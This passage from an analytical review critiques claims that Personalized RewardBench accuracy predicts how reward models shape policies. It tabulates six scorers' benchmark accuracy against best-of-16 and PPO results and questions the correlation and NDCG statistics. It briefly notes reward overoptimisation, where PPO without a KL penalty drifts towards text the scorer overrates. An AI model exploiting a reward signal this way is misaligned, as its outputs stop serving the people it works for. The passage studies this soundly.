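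They also report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, chosen by testing the policy on the nine tasks. This checkpoint is near the top of the overoptimisation curve. A developer without a reliable measure of quality wouldn't know when to stop training, so differences between scorers could be larger in practice.

### What Personalized RewardBench predicts

Personalized RewardBench pairs replies that differ in how well they meet a user's rubric. Ma and colleagues claim that a scorer's accuracy on these pairs is a "faithful predictor" of how it will affect a policy's replies. They tested six scalar reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using best-of-16 sampling and PPO training. A larger Qwen model judged how well the policy's replies met each user's rubric.

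| Scorer | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six scorers, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ranking would produce a correlation at least this high about a third of the time for best-of-16 and about a quarter of the time for PPO.

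The benchmark was most wrong about InternLM2-1.8B. The model scored barely above chance on the pairs, so a tester who relied on the benchmark would have discarded it first, but it produced the second-best results in both settings.

Ma and colleagues emphasize NDCG more, a measure that gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. Their benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the two parts of Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench. But under the same formula, a random ranking of six scorers averages about 0.70, and a ranking that puts the best scorer first and shuffles the other five averages 0.94. The high NDCG therefore reflects little more than correctly ranking InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking would also do one time in six.

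The benchmark outperformed both other benchmarks on every measure Ma and colleagues report, but the differences are again based on six scorers. The comparison also favours their benchmark, because the judge used the same kind of rubric that defines the chosen and rejected answers.

Ma and colleagues support their rankings with 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each scorer's accuracy in each subject area. These intervals, based on about a thousand pairs per area, don't show whether accuracy predicts training results, because the sample for that question is only six scorers. Even the accuracy ranking is uncertain in the middle, where two Skywork models are 0.1 points apart.

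The PPO results are also unstable. PPO left the policy worse than it started in 7 of the 18 combinations of scorer and subject area, while best-of-16 improved on the starting policy in all 18. With Skywork-V2-8B, the score in Society fell from 0.138 to 0.022, even though that scorer was 71.9% accurate there. Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward included no penalty for drifting towards text that the scorer overrated. Repeated runs could show whether the same scorers fail each time or the ranking depends partly on luck.

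Some of the ranking may reflect real differences between the scorers. InternLM2-7B also produced a better policy than InternLM2-20B in the human votes Frick and colleagues collected, with Arena scores of 1,204 and 1,173.

People did not judge the trained policies in Ma and colleagues' study. The Qwen judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs compare an answer written to meet a rubric with one written to avoid it. Replies from two versions of the same small policy are likely to be much more alike. In the film-pitch study, people did rate the trained policies, but the study reported no ranking accuracy for its pairs. A direct test would need both ranking accuracy and human ratings of the trained policies for each scorer, and far more than six scorers.
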